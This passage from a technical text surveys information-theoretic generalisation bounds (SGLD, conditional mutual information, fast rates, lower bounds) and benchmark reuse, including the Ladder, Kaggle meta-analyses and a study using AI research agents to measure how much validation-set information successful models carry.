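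Suppose L = 1, the step size is 1/t, the noise variance equals the step size, and the algorithm makes ten passes over 10,000 examples. The information is then at most 6.3 nats, and the gap in classification error is at most 1.8 percentage points. A hundred passes would raise the limit on the gap only to 1.9 points, because the later steps are small. If the step size and noise variance were both fixed at 0.01, the limit would be 16 points after ten passes and 50 after a hundred.

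The limit of 1.8 points on the gap requires so much noise that SGLD hardly learns from the data. With small steps and enough time, SGLD approximately samples from a Gibbs distribution with β = 2η/σ². When the noise variance equals the step size, β is only 2. If Q weights predictors equally, a predictor with a training loss of 0 is then only about seven times as likely as one with a training loss of 1. To reach the β of 645 from the earlier example, the noise variance would have to be 322 times smaller, which would raise the limit on the gap to 32 points, ten times the Gibbs algorithm's limit of 3.2.

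Much of this difference arises because the sum counts all the information in the path, although later noise hides some of what earlier steps revealed. Pensia and colleagues note that an earlier analysis gives a better bound, of order 1/n, for the final weights when the algorithm samples examples uniformly. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) and *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) also obtain tighter bounds for this kind of training.

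Noise also reduces accuracy. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, Pensia and colleagues show that constant noise can increase the training loss by up to dσ²/(2η), where d is the number of weights. With β = 645, this bound is 0.016 for ten weights but 1.6 for a thousand, which is uninformative if the loss ranges from 0 to 1. The number of weights therefore matters for accuracy, although it does not appear in the bound on information.

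Most people train without adding noise, in which case I(S;W) can be infinite. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, continues a line of work that adds noise only in the proof. The real weights follow their usual path, while a second, imaginary path takes the same steps with noise added. The proof bounds the information the noisy weights contain about the training data, then adds a term for how much the noise changes the loss. More noise reduces the information term but raises the loss term, so the bound is tightest when small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

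Earlier versions fixed the amount of noise before training. Partohaghighi lets the amount depend on previous training steps, so that it can be larger for weights that matter less. If the amount then depends on the training data, the bound generally needs an additional term, because the amount itself can carry information about the data.

### Predicting quantities

The same theorem covers regression, where the predictor returns a number instead of a label. The simplest case is a loss with a fixed range, such as the error in a predicted house price, with any error above $100,000 counted as $100,000. This loss has σ = $50,000. With 10,000 houses and 20.8 nats of information, the training error is at most about $3,200 below the average error on new houses.

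Squared error has no upper limit, and it is not sub-Gaussian even when the prediction errors are normal. But overfitting makes the training error too low, and a squared error can't fall below zero, so we only need to limit the lower tail. If every possible predictor has normal errors with mean zero and variance at most v, the proof of the main theorem gives

generalisation gap ≤ 2v √( I(S;W) / n ).

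With v = 1, 10,000 examples and 20.8 nats, the average squared error on the training data is at most 0.09 too low. The limit v must hold for every predictor that training could return, including bad ones. Bu and colleagues derive their bound under more general conditions on the loss than earlier work used.

Suppose an ordinary least squares regression with 100 observations and ten features includes all the features that matter, and the noise has variance 1. The average squared error is 0.9 on the training data and 1.1 on fresh outcomes for the same inputs, so the gap is 0.2. With this noise variance, the gap is always twice the number of features divided by the number of observations. The information bound gives no limit on the gap, because the fitted weights are exact functions of continuous data and so contain infinite information about the data. Rounding the weights or adding noise to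 them makes the bound finite.

This gap concerns the model's predictions. The LARS experiment described earlier measured bias in the regression coefficients. That is also selection bias, but it matters to people who want to interpret a model, not only use it to predict.

### Replaying old data

In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another. Training on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to keep a small buffer of old examples and mix them into the training data for each new task.

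Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, apply the mutual-information bound to this method. If the buffer holds b old examples and the current task has n new ones, their first bound is the average over possible buffers of

√( 2σ² I(W; buffer, new data) / (b + n) ).

The information here includes anything the model retains about the stored examples from training on the earlier tasks. For SGLD, they replace the maximum length L of a step with a measure of how much the step's direction varies between batches. If every batch would move the weights in the same direction, the move gives no information about which batch the algorithm used.

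Their theorem assumes that the choice of stored examples is independent of the final model, although the model trains on those examples. We can avoid this assumption if we calculate the information separately for each possible choice and the choice does not depend on what the examples contain.

More seriously, they treat the training error as an unbiased estimate of the average error over all tasks, which is generally true only if the buffer holds all the old data. Suppose there are five tasks, and the model trains on 2,000 new examples and 100 from each of the four earlier tasks. The current task then makes up 83% of the training data but only a fifth of the average over tasks. A fixed model that is always right on the current task and always wrong on the others has a training error of 17% and an average error of 80%. Because this model doesn't depend on the data, the bound would put the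 gap at zero, but it is 63 percentage points. The bound is correct if we measure the error on new examples in the same proportions as the training data.

This also affects their conclusion about buffer size. They prove that the bound is smallest for the smallest buffer, and present this as a reason why a few stored examples can reduce forgetting. But with a small buffer, the mixture is almost entirely new data, so a small gap on it provides little evidence about performance on old tasks.

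Their experiments split the ten classes in each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), into five two-class tasks. The gap and the estimated bounds both fell with more training examples, and a small buffer did about as well as a larger one. With SGLD on MNIST, smaller steps and more noise gave lower bounds, as the theory predicts. These tests used refined bounds based on the model's losses instead of its weights, because the information in millions of weights is too hard to estimate.

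## Sharper bounds for learning algorithms and their proven limits

The bound based on I(S;W) gives no limit on the generalisation gap for one of the simplest procedures in statistics, taking an average. Suppose a learner predicts a normally distributed quantity with variance σ² by the average W of n observations, and we score predictions by squared error. The expected squared error is σ²(n − 1)/n for the training observations and σ²(n + 1)/n for new ones, so the generalisation gap is 2σ²/n, or 0.02 when n = 100 and σ = 1. But W, like the regression weights discussed earlier, is an exact function of continuous data, so I(S;W) is infinite.

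Rounding W or adding noise to it would give a finite bound, but only for a different predictor. Several fixes keep the original predictor and measure information differently.

### One example at a time

The gap is an average over the training examples Z_1, ..., Z_n. For each one, we compare the predictor's loss on that example with its loss on a new one. Bu and colleagues therefore apply the lemma about dependent variables to W and one example at a time. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, this gives

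|generalisation gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( 2σ² I(W;Z_i) ).

For independent examples, this bound is never larger than the one based on I(S;W), because the terms I(W;Z_i) add up to at most I(S;W). Their sum can be much smaller. For the sample mean with n = 100, the other 99 observations mask most of the effect of any single one, and I(W;Z_i) is ½ log(n/(n − 1)), or 0.005 nats.

Squared error isn't sub-Gaussian, but its lower tail is light enough for the argument to work, and the bound is

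σ² · ((n + 1)/n) · √( 2 log(n/(n − 1)) ).

With 100 observations, the bound is 0.143, seven times the true gap. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the true gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so with 10,000 observations the bound is 71 times the gap.

Bounds with a square root can still be close to the true gap. In another of Bu and colleagues' examples, the data are random normal vectors in the plane, and the learner picks the direction in which their average points. Its score on a vector is how far the vector extends in that direction. The true gap is √(π/(2n)), or 0.125 for 100 vectors. The information about each vector is close to π/(4n) nats when n is large, so the bound approaches the true gap. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) gives a second example, in which a learner reports the majority among n coin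 tosses but reverses its answer nearly half the time. For this learner, even the bound based on I(S;W) is only about 25% too high.

Considering each example separately also tightens the limit for noisy training. For ten passes over 10,000 examples with a step size of 1/t, Pensia and colleagues' method limited the gap to 1.8 percentage points. Counting only the steps that used a given example towards the information about it lowers the limit to about 1.3 points.

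This repair also fails for some learners. A threshold rule, for example, answers "yes" when a measurement reaches some cutoff. If a perfect cutoff exists, a natural learner sets its cutoff at the smallest training measurement labelled "yes". With 1,000 examples, it is wrong on only about 0.1% of new cases. But its cutoff exactly copies one training measurement. Each of the n examples has about a 1 in n chance of being the one copied, whereas the cutoff would never exactly match an independent measurement. I(W;Z_i) is therefore infinite for every example.

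### Recognising the training examples

An algorithm that copies one training example into its output does little harm, but if that example is an exact real number, the output contains infinite information about the data. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this problem by measuring how well someone could recognise the training examples from the output, rather than how well they could reconstruct them.

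Imagine drawing 2n examples and arranging them in n pairs. A fair coin U_i decides which member of pair i goes into the training set, and the other member, called the ghost, plays no part in training. We then show an observer all the pairs Z̃ and the trained predictor W. The conditional mutual information,

CMI = I(W;U | Z̃),

is the amount that W reveals about the coin tosses to someone who already knows the pairs. The ghosts exist only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need any extra data.

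The n fair coins have a total entropy of n log 2, and observing W can't reduce the uncertainty about them by more than that. CMI is therefore at most n log 2, even for a learner that outputs its whole training set.

To bound the gap, take the loss on each ghost minus the loss on its training partner, and average over the pairs. The expected value of this average is the generalisation gap. If we used a new set of coins to label the members of each pair, independently of W, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign, and the average would be zero. For losses between 0 and 1, it would be sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/√n, so the lemma gives

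|generalisation gap| ≤ √( 2 CMI / n ).

The threshold learner's cutoff has probability 1/2 of falling at the smallest candidate labelled "yes", 1/4 of falling at the second smallest, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, so CMI is at most 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, however precise the measurements are. With 1,000 examples, the bound on the gap is 5.3 percentage points.

*Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* combines the two repairs by measuring what W reveals about each coin separately. It bounds the threshold learner's gap by about 4/n, or 0.4 points, because the cutoff reveals a lot about a few coins and nothing about the rest.

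CMI does not help with the sample mean, however. Someone who knows the pairs can compute the average for each of the 2^n possible training sets. With continuous data, no two of these averages are equal, so the exact value of W determines every coin flip. CMI then reaches its maximum of n log 2, although the gap is only 2σ²/n.

CMI also provides a common way to derive several older guarantees. For linear classifiers on perfectly separable data, Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, proved the limit in the last row of this table:

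| What we know about the learner | Limit on CMI, in nats |
|---|---|
| It returns one of k predictors | log k |
| Its output depends on only k of the n examples, which it selects | k log(2n) |
| It is a suitable learner for a family of VC dimension d | d log n + 2 |
| It is differentially private with parameter ε and δ = 0 | ε²n/2 |
| It is a support vector machine with d features and separable data | 2(d + 1) log 2 |

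The privacy row bounds the gap by exactly ε. The limit in the VC row holds for at least one learner with the lowest possible training error, but not for all such learners. Steinke and Zakynthinou hoped to replace this limit with one proportional to d, but Haghifam and colleagues showed that this is impossible for some families if the learner has to return a member of the family.

### When the gap shrinks like 1/n

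If a predictor makes no training errors, we can replace the square root with a much better bound. Suppose its error on new cases is p. In a fraction p of the pairs, it is wrong on one member and right on the other. The wrong one must be the ghost, so these errors alone reveal at least p log 2 nats about each coin on average. Since the coins are independent, we can add this up over the pairs and get np log 2 ≤ CMI, or

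p ≤ CMI / (n log 2).

For the threshold learner with 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.2%, twice the true error of 0.1%. For a support vector machine with ten features and 10,000 separable examples, the bound is 0.22%.

The bound improves because small error rates are easier to rule out than small differences between large ones. A predictor that is wrong on 1% of cases has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting all 1,000 examples right. Telling an error rate of 49% from one of 50% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. When the training error is not zero, Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound is twice the training error plus 3 CMI/n, which is useful only when the training error is low.

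Fast rates are also possible when even the best predictor makes errors. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds*, show this for the sample mean. They replace the loss with the excess loss,

r(w,z) = (w − z)² − (μ − z)²,

where μ is the true mean. The second term doesn't depend on the predictor and has the same average on old and new data, so subtracting it leaves the gap unchanged. But it removes most of the noise, because when w is close to μ the two terms nearly cancel. They treat the excess loss as sub-Gaussian with parameter 2σ²/√n, which gives a bound of about 2σ²/n.

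That is an approximation, since the excess loss contains a product of two normal variables. We can avoid it by putting X = −r/(2σ²) into the Donsker–Varadhan formula, for which the average of e^X is exactly 1 when w and z are independent. The result is

generalisation gap ≤ σ² ( log(n/(n − 1)) + 1/n ).

With 100 observations and σ = 1, this gives 0.02005, compared with the true value of 0.02 and the earlier bound of 0.143. Both bounds use the same information, so the earlier one was loose because of how it measured noise.

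The same method works whenever the excess loss varies little for predictors that are nearly as good as the best one. Wu and colleagues require that, for some constants η > 0 and c between 0 and 1,

log E[exp(−ηr)] ≤ −cη E[r]

when the predictor and the example are independent. For a learner that minimises training loss, the gap is then at most Σ I(W;Z_i)/(cηn). If the information about each example is of order 1/n, as it is for the sample mean, this limit falls like 1/n. Classification problems can meet the condition if the labels are not too noisy. To check it, though, an analyst needs to know something about the best predictor, which is what the learner is trying to find.

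### What losses reveal about neural networks

The proof for predictors without training errors uses only their errors on the pairs, not their weights. This matters for neural networks, whose millions of weights could reveal nearly every coin. By the data-processing inequality, a network's losses on the pairs reveal no more about the coins than its predictions do, and its predictions reveal no more than its weights. Steinke and Zakynthinou call the information in the losses the evaluated CMI.

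In *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, Hellström and Durisi (2022) derive several bounds from the average information that the two losses in a pair provide about its coin. The square-root bound has the form already seen. The linear bound is a multiple of the training error plus a multiple of the information. A third bound limits the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one whose mean is the network's training error and one whose mean is halfway between the training and test errors.

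To compare them, suppose a network is wrong on 10% of new images. If it makes no training errors, the two losses in a pair reveal 0.069 nats about the coin. If it is wrong on 2% of the training images, and errors within a pair are independent, they reveal 0.030 nats. The bounds then limit the test error as follows:

| Bound | Training error 0% | Training error 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 37% | 27% |
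| Linear | 19% | 13% |
| KL divergence between coins | 13% | 13% |
| For no training errors only | 10% | – |

These figures assume that the observer sees the losses but not the images. In the published theorems, she also sees the images, which can increase the information because she may know which images are hard for a network that hasn't trained on them.

Hellström and Durisi tested their bounds on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The KL bound gave a tighter limit on test error than the square-root and linear bounds in some of these experiments, but not all. They also report that bounds based on weights tend to grow as training continues, while an earlier bound based on predictions stays stable.

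These bounds are more useful for explaining why a training method works than for measuring how well a network performs. To estimate the information, a researcher has to record losses on images that the network didn't train on, and the average of those losses already estimates the test error. The bounds are especially useful as explanations when someone can derive a limit on the information from the method's design. Haghifam and colleagues showed that the losses of any classifier from a family of VC dimension d, trained on n examples, reveal at most d log(6n) nats. With a dimension of 10, 10,000 examples and no training errors, the test error is at most 1.6%.

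They also proved that if a learner never makes training errors, its expected test error goes to zero as n grows if and only if its evaluated CMI grows more slowly than n.

### Threshold rules that must reveal their data

The threshold learner had infinite I(S;W) because it copied an example. Bassily and colleagues proved a limit on how far a different learner could reduce this information. When measurements can take N different values, every learner that must return a threshold rule with no training errors reveals at least on the order of (log log N)/n² bits about its sample for some distribution of the data.

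The proof uses training sets that differ in only two examples. One has measurement i and the label "no", and the other has a higher measurement j and the label "yes". All the other examples are copies of the lowest measurement, labelled "no". The learner's cutoff must be above i and no higher than j. We can record its choices in a table with a row for each i and a column for each j.

If N = 2^k, some row or column must contain at least k/2 different cutoffs, whatever the learner does, because each doubling of N forces at least one new cutoff. Take a row with many different cutoffs from the lower half of the measurements, and a column with many from the upper half. The cutoff in the cell where they cross is new to the column if it is in the lower half, and new to the row if it is in the upper half.

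Suppose a row has many cutoffs. We can then build a distribution that fixes i and picks j at random from the columns with different cutoffs. When the training set has the required form, the cutoff reveals j, which takes about log k bits to describe. The training set has this form with probability of order 1/n², which gives the theorem. The proof is similar for learners that can make random choices.

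*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removes the factor 1/n² by using the fact that a learner never needs the order of its examples. According to Haghifam and colleagues, Livni and Moran later extended the result to all accurate threshold learners, including those that make training errors or return other kinds of rules.

These theorems show that I(S;W) cannot explain why threshold rules are learnable from continuous data under every distribution. The lower bound is much less of a problem for data on a computer, because log log N grows extremely slowly and is only 6 bits for 64-bit measurements. The worst distribution also depends on the learner. Bassily and colleagues show that for any family of VC dimension d and any known distribution of measurements, some learner needs only on the order of d log n bits, whatever the value of N. CMI avoids the problem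 completely, since it is at most 2 bits for the simple learner that copies an example.

### Accurate learners in many dimensions

CMI also has limits, which appear when a predictor has many more weights than there are training examples. Researchers usually study these limits in stochastic convex optimisation, where a learner picks a vector w of d weights, often from a ball of radius 1, to minimise the average of a convex loss whose slope is bounded. Some standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, can do this with a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

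The information they reveal does depend on d. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that if a learner comes within ε of the lowest possible loss using n examples, then for some distribution

I(S;W) ≥ Σ I(W;Z_i) ≥ c · d / (ε⁵n⁶),

where c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. The bounds based on I(S;W) and on individual examples therefore both grow with d.

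The problem in the proof is again to estimate a mean. Each example z is a vector with d coordinates of ±1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between w and z. Suppose there are 100 examples with 10,000 coordinates, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the learner returns their average. An example's inner product with this average shows whether it was in the training set. The inner product is around 0 for a new example, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and around 0.01 for a training example, which contributed a hundredth of the average. These values are ten standard deviations apart, so the average reveals almost exactly which examples the learner used.

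The generalisation gap is nevertheless only 2/n, or 0.02. Every vector in the ball has a gap of order 1/√n at most, regardless of the number of coordinates or how the learner chose the vector. But if a learner's training loss is within order 1/n of the minimum, then by Livni's theorem, the information is at least of order d/n, so the bound on the gap is at least of order √d/n. With 100 examples and 10,000 coordinates, that bound is at least of order 1.

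The theorem is much weaker for less accurate learners. If the excess loss is of order 1/√n, the information only has to be at least of order d/n^(7/2). With 100 examples and ignoring constants, this makes the bound worse than 1/√n only if there are more than about ten million coordinates.

Adding noise to the weights doesn't avoid the theorem, because it applies to every accurate learner. Too little noise leaves the information in place, and too much makes the learner inaccurate. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) had already proved that bounds based on I(S;W), CMI, several of their variants and PAC-Bayes (which compares the learner's distribution over predictors with one fixed in advance) fail to give the best possible rate for gradient descent. Analysing a copy of the final weights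 with added normally distributed noise did not fix this. In 2024, Attias and colleagues extended the CMI result from gradient descent to every learner that is accurate with high probability.

### Small losses that reveal a lot

Even a learner's losses can reveal too much for the usual bound to be useful. In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) studies the difference between the two losses in each pair, which is the least revealing of the standard observations. The theorem covers a class of linear predictors with at least on the order of n coordinates, including regularised logistic regression. If a learner reaches a given accuracy with the smallest possible number of examples, up to a constant factor, then for some distribution its loss differences must reveal on the order of n bits. The usual bound on the gap then stays above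 a constant as n grows, while the true gap is at most of order 1/√n.

In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the loss on a ghost is higher than the loss on its training partner by about 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the sign of the difference reveals how the coin landed almost every time. The bound is √(2 log 2) times the range of the loss, which is 4, or about 4.7. That is more than the largest possible loss and over 200 times the true gap.

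The bound is loose because it uses the largest possible loss difference instead of the typical one. Scaling it by the root-mean-square loss difference gives the right order in Yueksel's setting. But the gap is an average of these differences, so it can't exceed their root-mean-square, and the information term doesn't improve the order of the bound.

Yueksel also calculated how much noise would hide the coins. If the excess loss is ε and we add normal noise with standard deviation τ to each loss difference, the remaining information is of order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits in the worst case. Noise as large as the excess loss still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair. The theorem's upper and lower constants are far apart (the lower is about 0.0004 in one case), so it describes how the information grows but not its actual value.

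This difficulty does not arise when we count the errors of a classifier that makes none in training. Its loss differences are either 0 or 1, so a difference can't be tiny and still reveal which example was used for training. An observer who sees only the two losses learns exactly p log 2 nats per pair, where p is the test error.

### Ways around the limits

One response is to measure the information in a compressed copy of the predictor. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, randomly project the weights onto far fewer dimensions and then round them. Their bound has one term for the CMI of the compressed predictor and another for how much compression changes the gap. It is of order 1/√n for the problems on which the standard bounds fail in the theorems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues.

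They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, because every learner has a compressed counterpart that has a similar generalisation gap but does not memorise its data. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which are about accurate learners, because the counterpart may have a much higher loss. In Livni's example, no predictor has a gap above order 1/√n, so even a learner that ignores its data stays within that bound.

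Another approach is to leave out information that doesn't affect the loss. In Zamani and colleagues' setting, each record has a private part X and a part Y that determines the loss. If the learner reveals at most ε nats about the private parts of all n records, it reveals at most H(Y|X) + ε/n nats per record about Y, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y left once X is known. This can help when most of what a learner reveals is irrelevant to its task. It doesn't help with Livni's example, because the loss there depends on every coordinate.

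Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, point to a case in which uniform stability, an older method, works but most bounds based on KL divergence fail. A learner is uniformly stable if replacing one training example never changes its loss on any example by much. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, replacing one of the 100 vectors moves their average by at most 0.02, which changes the loss by at most 0.08. The gap is therefore at most 0.08, compared with its true value of 0.02, and the same limit holds for any number of coordinates. Stability works here because it measures how much the loss changes, while mutual information measures how easily the change can be detected.

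## Reused test sets and benchmarks

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's error only if nobody has used it to choose the model. Machine learning researchers compare their models on the same few public test sets, or benchmarks, for years. One of the most popular is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that has appeared in tens of thousands of papers. Most of its users report results on the same 50,000 photographs.

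If one group trains 50 versions of a network and publishes the one that scores highest on those pictures, part of its lead is luck. Another group may then copy the design, try 50 changes to it and publish the best result. Their model depends on the test pictures through both their own scores and the copied design. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, observe that newer models inherit information about the test set in this way. In Russo and Zou's terms, the selection rule T now includes the choices of a whole research field, so nobody could write it down.

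Test items can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. For example, a language model may train on web pages that contain a benchmark's questions and answers. Contamination can inflate a model's score even if nobody used scores to choose a model. Youssef Allouah and John Duchi note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that hiding the test items prevents contamination but not adaptive overfitting, because developers still respond to the scores. Scores reveal much less than the items do. A score on 50,000 pictures can take 50,001 values, so it reveals at most 16 bits, while the correct labels for those pictures amount to about 500,000 bits.

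### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions, withholds the labels of its test cases and divides the cases into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant could exploit the public scores. She makes many submissions, each a random yes-or-no guess for every case, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each case. The vote adds up their small chance agreements with the public labels, much as the analyst with 2,500 averages added up small errors. With 4,000 public labels and 1,000 random submissions, her vote gets about 61% of the public labels right but 50% of the private ones, because she has learned only about the public labels.

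Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, an algorithm that publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the record, which is the lowest error published so far. If a submission's error is lower than the record by more than a fixed step size η, the Ladder publishes that error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the record. With a record of 20% and a step of 1 percentage point, a submission with an error of 19.5% gets the reply "20%", and one with 18.3% gets "18%".

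The proof bounds how much a contestant can learn. Every new record lowers the published error by at least η, so there can be at most about 1/η records. A list of the records and when they occurred is enough to describe all the replies to k submissions, and it takes about (1/η) log₂(k/η) bits. By the description-length theorem, test errors are within order √(log(k/η)/(ηn)) of the true errors, where n is the number of test cases. Rounding and unreported improvements add an error of at most η. A smaller η reduces this second error but increases the first by allowing more records. The two errors balance when η is of order ((log k)/n)^(1/3), apart from a small logarithmic correction, and the total error is then of the same order.

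With 50,000 test cases, the theorem limits the Ladder's error to about 10 percentage points after 10,000 submissions and 11 after 100,000. If the leaderboard published exact scores, the majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points with 10,000 submissions and 29 with 100,000. The guarantee is weak for small numbers of submissions, but it hardly gets worse as they increase. The limit of about n² adaptive questions does not apply because the Ladder precisely estimates only the error of the best model so far.

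Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no step size and publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random guess. They also used it to re-score 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition. The ranking barely changed, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. However, the protection can fail with small test sets, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness that can lead to severe overfitting.

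### New test sets and Kaggle competitions

Most benchmarks publish exact scores and have no such protection, so the worst-case theory allowed serious overfitting. In 2019 two teams with some members in common measured how much had occurred.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test pictures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They split the change in a model's error into three parts:

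L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S and L_S′ are the model's errors on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its true errors on the populations they were drawn from. The first difference on the right is selection bias, the error from adapting to the old test set. The second arises if the new pictures are harder, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, sampling error is at most about 1 percentage point in 95% of cases, so it can't explain the drop.

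To tell whether adaptive overfitting or harder pictures had caused the drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old pictures, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones. But each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of models barely changed. The drop also nearly disappeared when they built an ImageNet test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting had contributed little to the drop.

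AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, provides a further check because, as Arora and Zhang note, its designers had developed it on an earlier dataset, possibly without using the 2012 pictures at all. Its accuracy fell by 12.5 points on the new test set, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best later model lost 10.7. This evidence is indirect, since harder pictures could hide a small amount of overfitting shared equally by all the models.

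Kaggle allows a more direct comparison because most of its competitions split the test cases into public and private sets at random. Any systematic difference between the two scores should therefore come from adapting to the public set. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They compared public and private scores for all submissions and for the best 10%. For competitions scored by accuracy, they also tested whether the differences were larger than expected by chance.

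They found little or no adaptive overfitting in most competitions. Among the best submissions, any effect was usually less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions had an obvious cause, such as a test set of 500 cases, or public and private parts from different people's brain recordings. One competition received 35,247 submissions and had only 696 public cases. With that many random guesses, the majority-vote attack could recover almost every label in a yes-or-no task.

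These contestants knew that private scores would decide the prizes, so they had a reason not to focus on raising their public scores. Researchers who compete on a public benchmark have no such incentive. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores usually move together, although both can vary considerably.

### Why reuse has done less damage than it could

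One explanation is that researchers build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. The average pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When two models make the same mistakes, luck moves their scores in the same direction, so choosing the higher-scoring one selects less on noise.

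This effect on selection bias can be estimated for 1,000 equally good models with an error of 24.4%, the average in their collection, and 50,000 test pictures. If the models' mistakes were independent, the best score would be too high by about 0.62 percentage points on average. With 85% agreement, the correlation between their mistakes is about 0.59, and the bias falls to about 0.40 points.

Using a standard union bound, Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers can test 257,397 models and have 95% confidence that every score is within 1 point of its true value. Accounting for similarity between the models increases this number about fourfold. Both figures apply to models that researchers chose without looking at the test scores. Similarity also helps when they choose models adaptively, but only if a small number of models can approximate every model they might have tried.

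Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt suggested that having many classes also helps reduce overfitting to a reused test set. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a yes-or-no task, but rules out only one option when there are 1,000 classes, so an attacker learns much less. Arora and Zhang object that the demonstration used an unnatural distribution, which leaves its relevance to ImageNet unclear.

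Other explanations concern how analysts behave. Blum and Hardt note that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the benchmark publishes exact scores. Tijana Zrnic and Hardt obtained better guarantees for analysts who make limited use of results from the distant past. Arora and Zhang call the idea that researchers work this way interesting but seemingly untestable, and add that it doesn't help anyone detect or avoid overfitting.

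Their own explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since the test set was created, and so knows everything about the field up to that point but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the number of bits this referee would need to reproduce its result. The instruction to train with a momentum of 0.9 is short because researchers already knew about momentum. But the referee would need a full explanation of batch normalisation, a training technique that came after ImageNet and may have become popular because it did well on ImageNet's test pictures.

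The description doesn't include a network's millions of weights. The referee trains a new network from random starting weights and should get a similar score. If the description has K bits, Arora and Zhang's bound on the true error p is the solution of

p = p̂ + √( 2 log 2 · p(1 − p) · (K + log₂(C/β)) / n ),

where p̂ is the test error, β is the permitted failure rate and C is a limit on the description length, set in advance. For ResNet-152, a widely used image network, they count 426 bits. Its test error is 4.49%, where an error means that the right category is not among the network's five best guesses. With n = 50,000, C = 5,000 and β = 5%, the true error is at most 7.39%.

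The count involves some judgement. If the referee has to learn the methods that ResNet took from AlexNet, the description grows to 729 bits and the limit on the error rises to 8.49%. Counting 10 bits for each English word, instead of 1 bit for each letter, raises these figures to 1,032 bits and 9.49%. All of these limits are useful, but none shows that the true error is as low as the score suggests.

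### Research agents that start afresh

Arora and Zhang's referee, who knows nothing of research since 2012, is hypothetical. AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code by itself, make a similar experiment possible because each new agent starts with no memory of earlier runs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu used agents based on the language model Claude Opus to test how much information from a validation set ends up in a successful model.

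The researchers used eight datasets. The tasks were to predict income from census records, classify artificial gene data, judge the sentiment of sentences, classify CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, generate images, model text, and predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. For each task, one agent, the explorer, changed its training code, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, repeating this up to several hundred times. They kept a separate holdout set that no agent saw.

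Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent summarized its strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). One summary for CIFAR-10 listed the layers of a standard image network, the training algorithm, the learning rate and the batch size. A third agent, the reproducer, trained a model using only this summary, some starter code and the training data. It had no access to the validation set or to the explorer's code or records.

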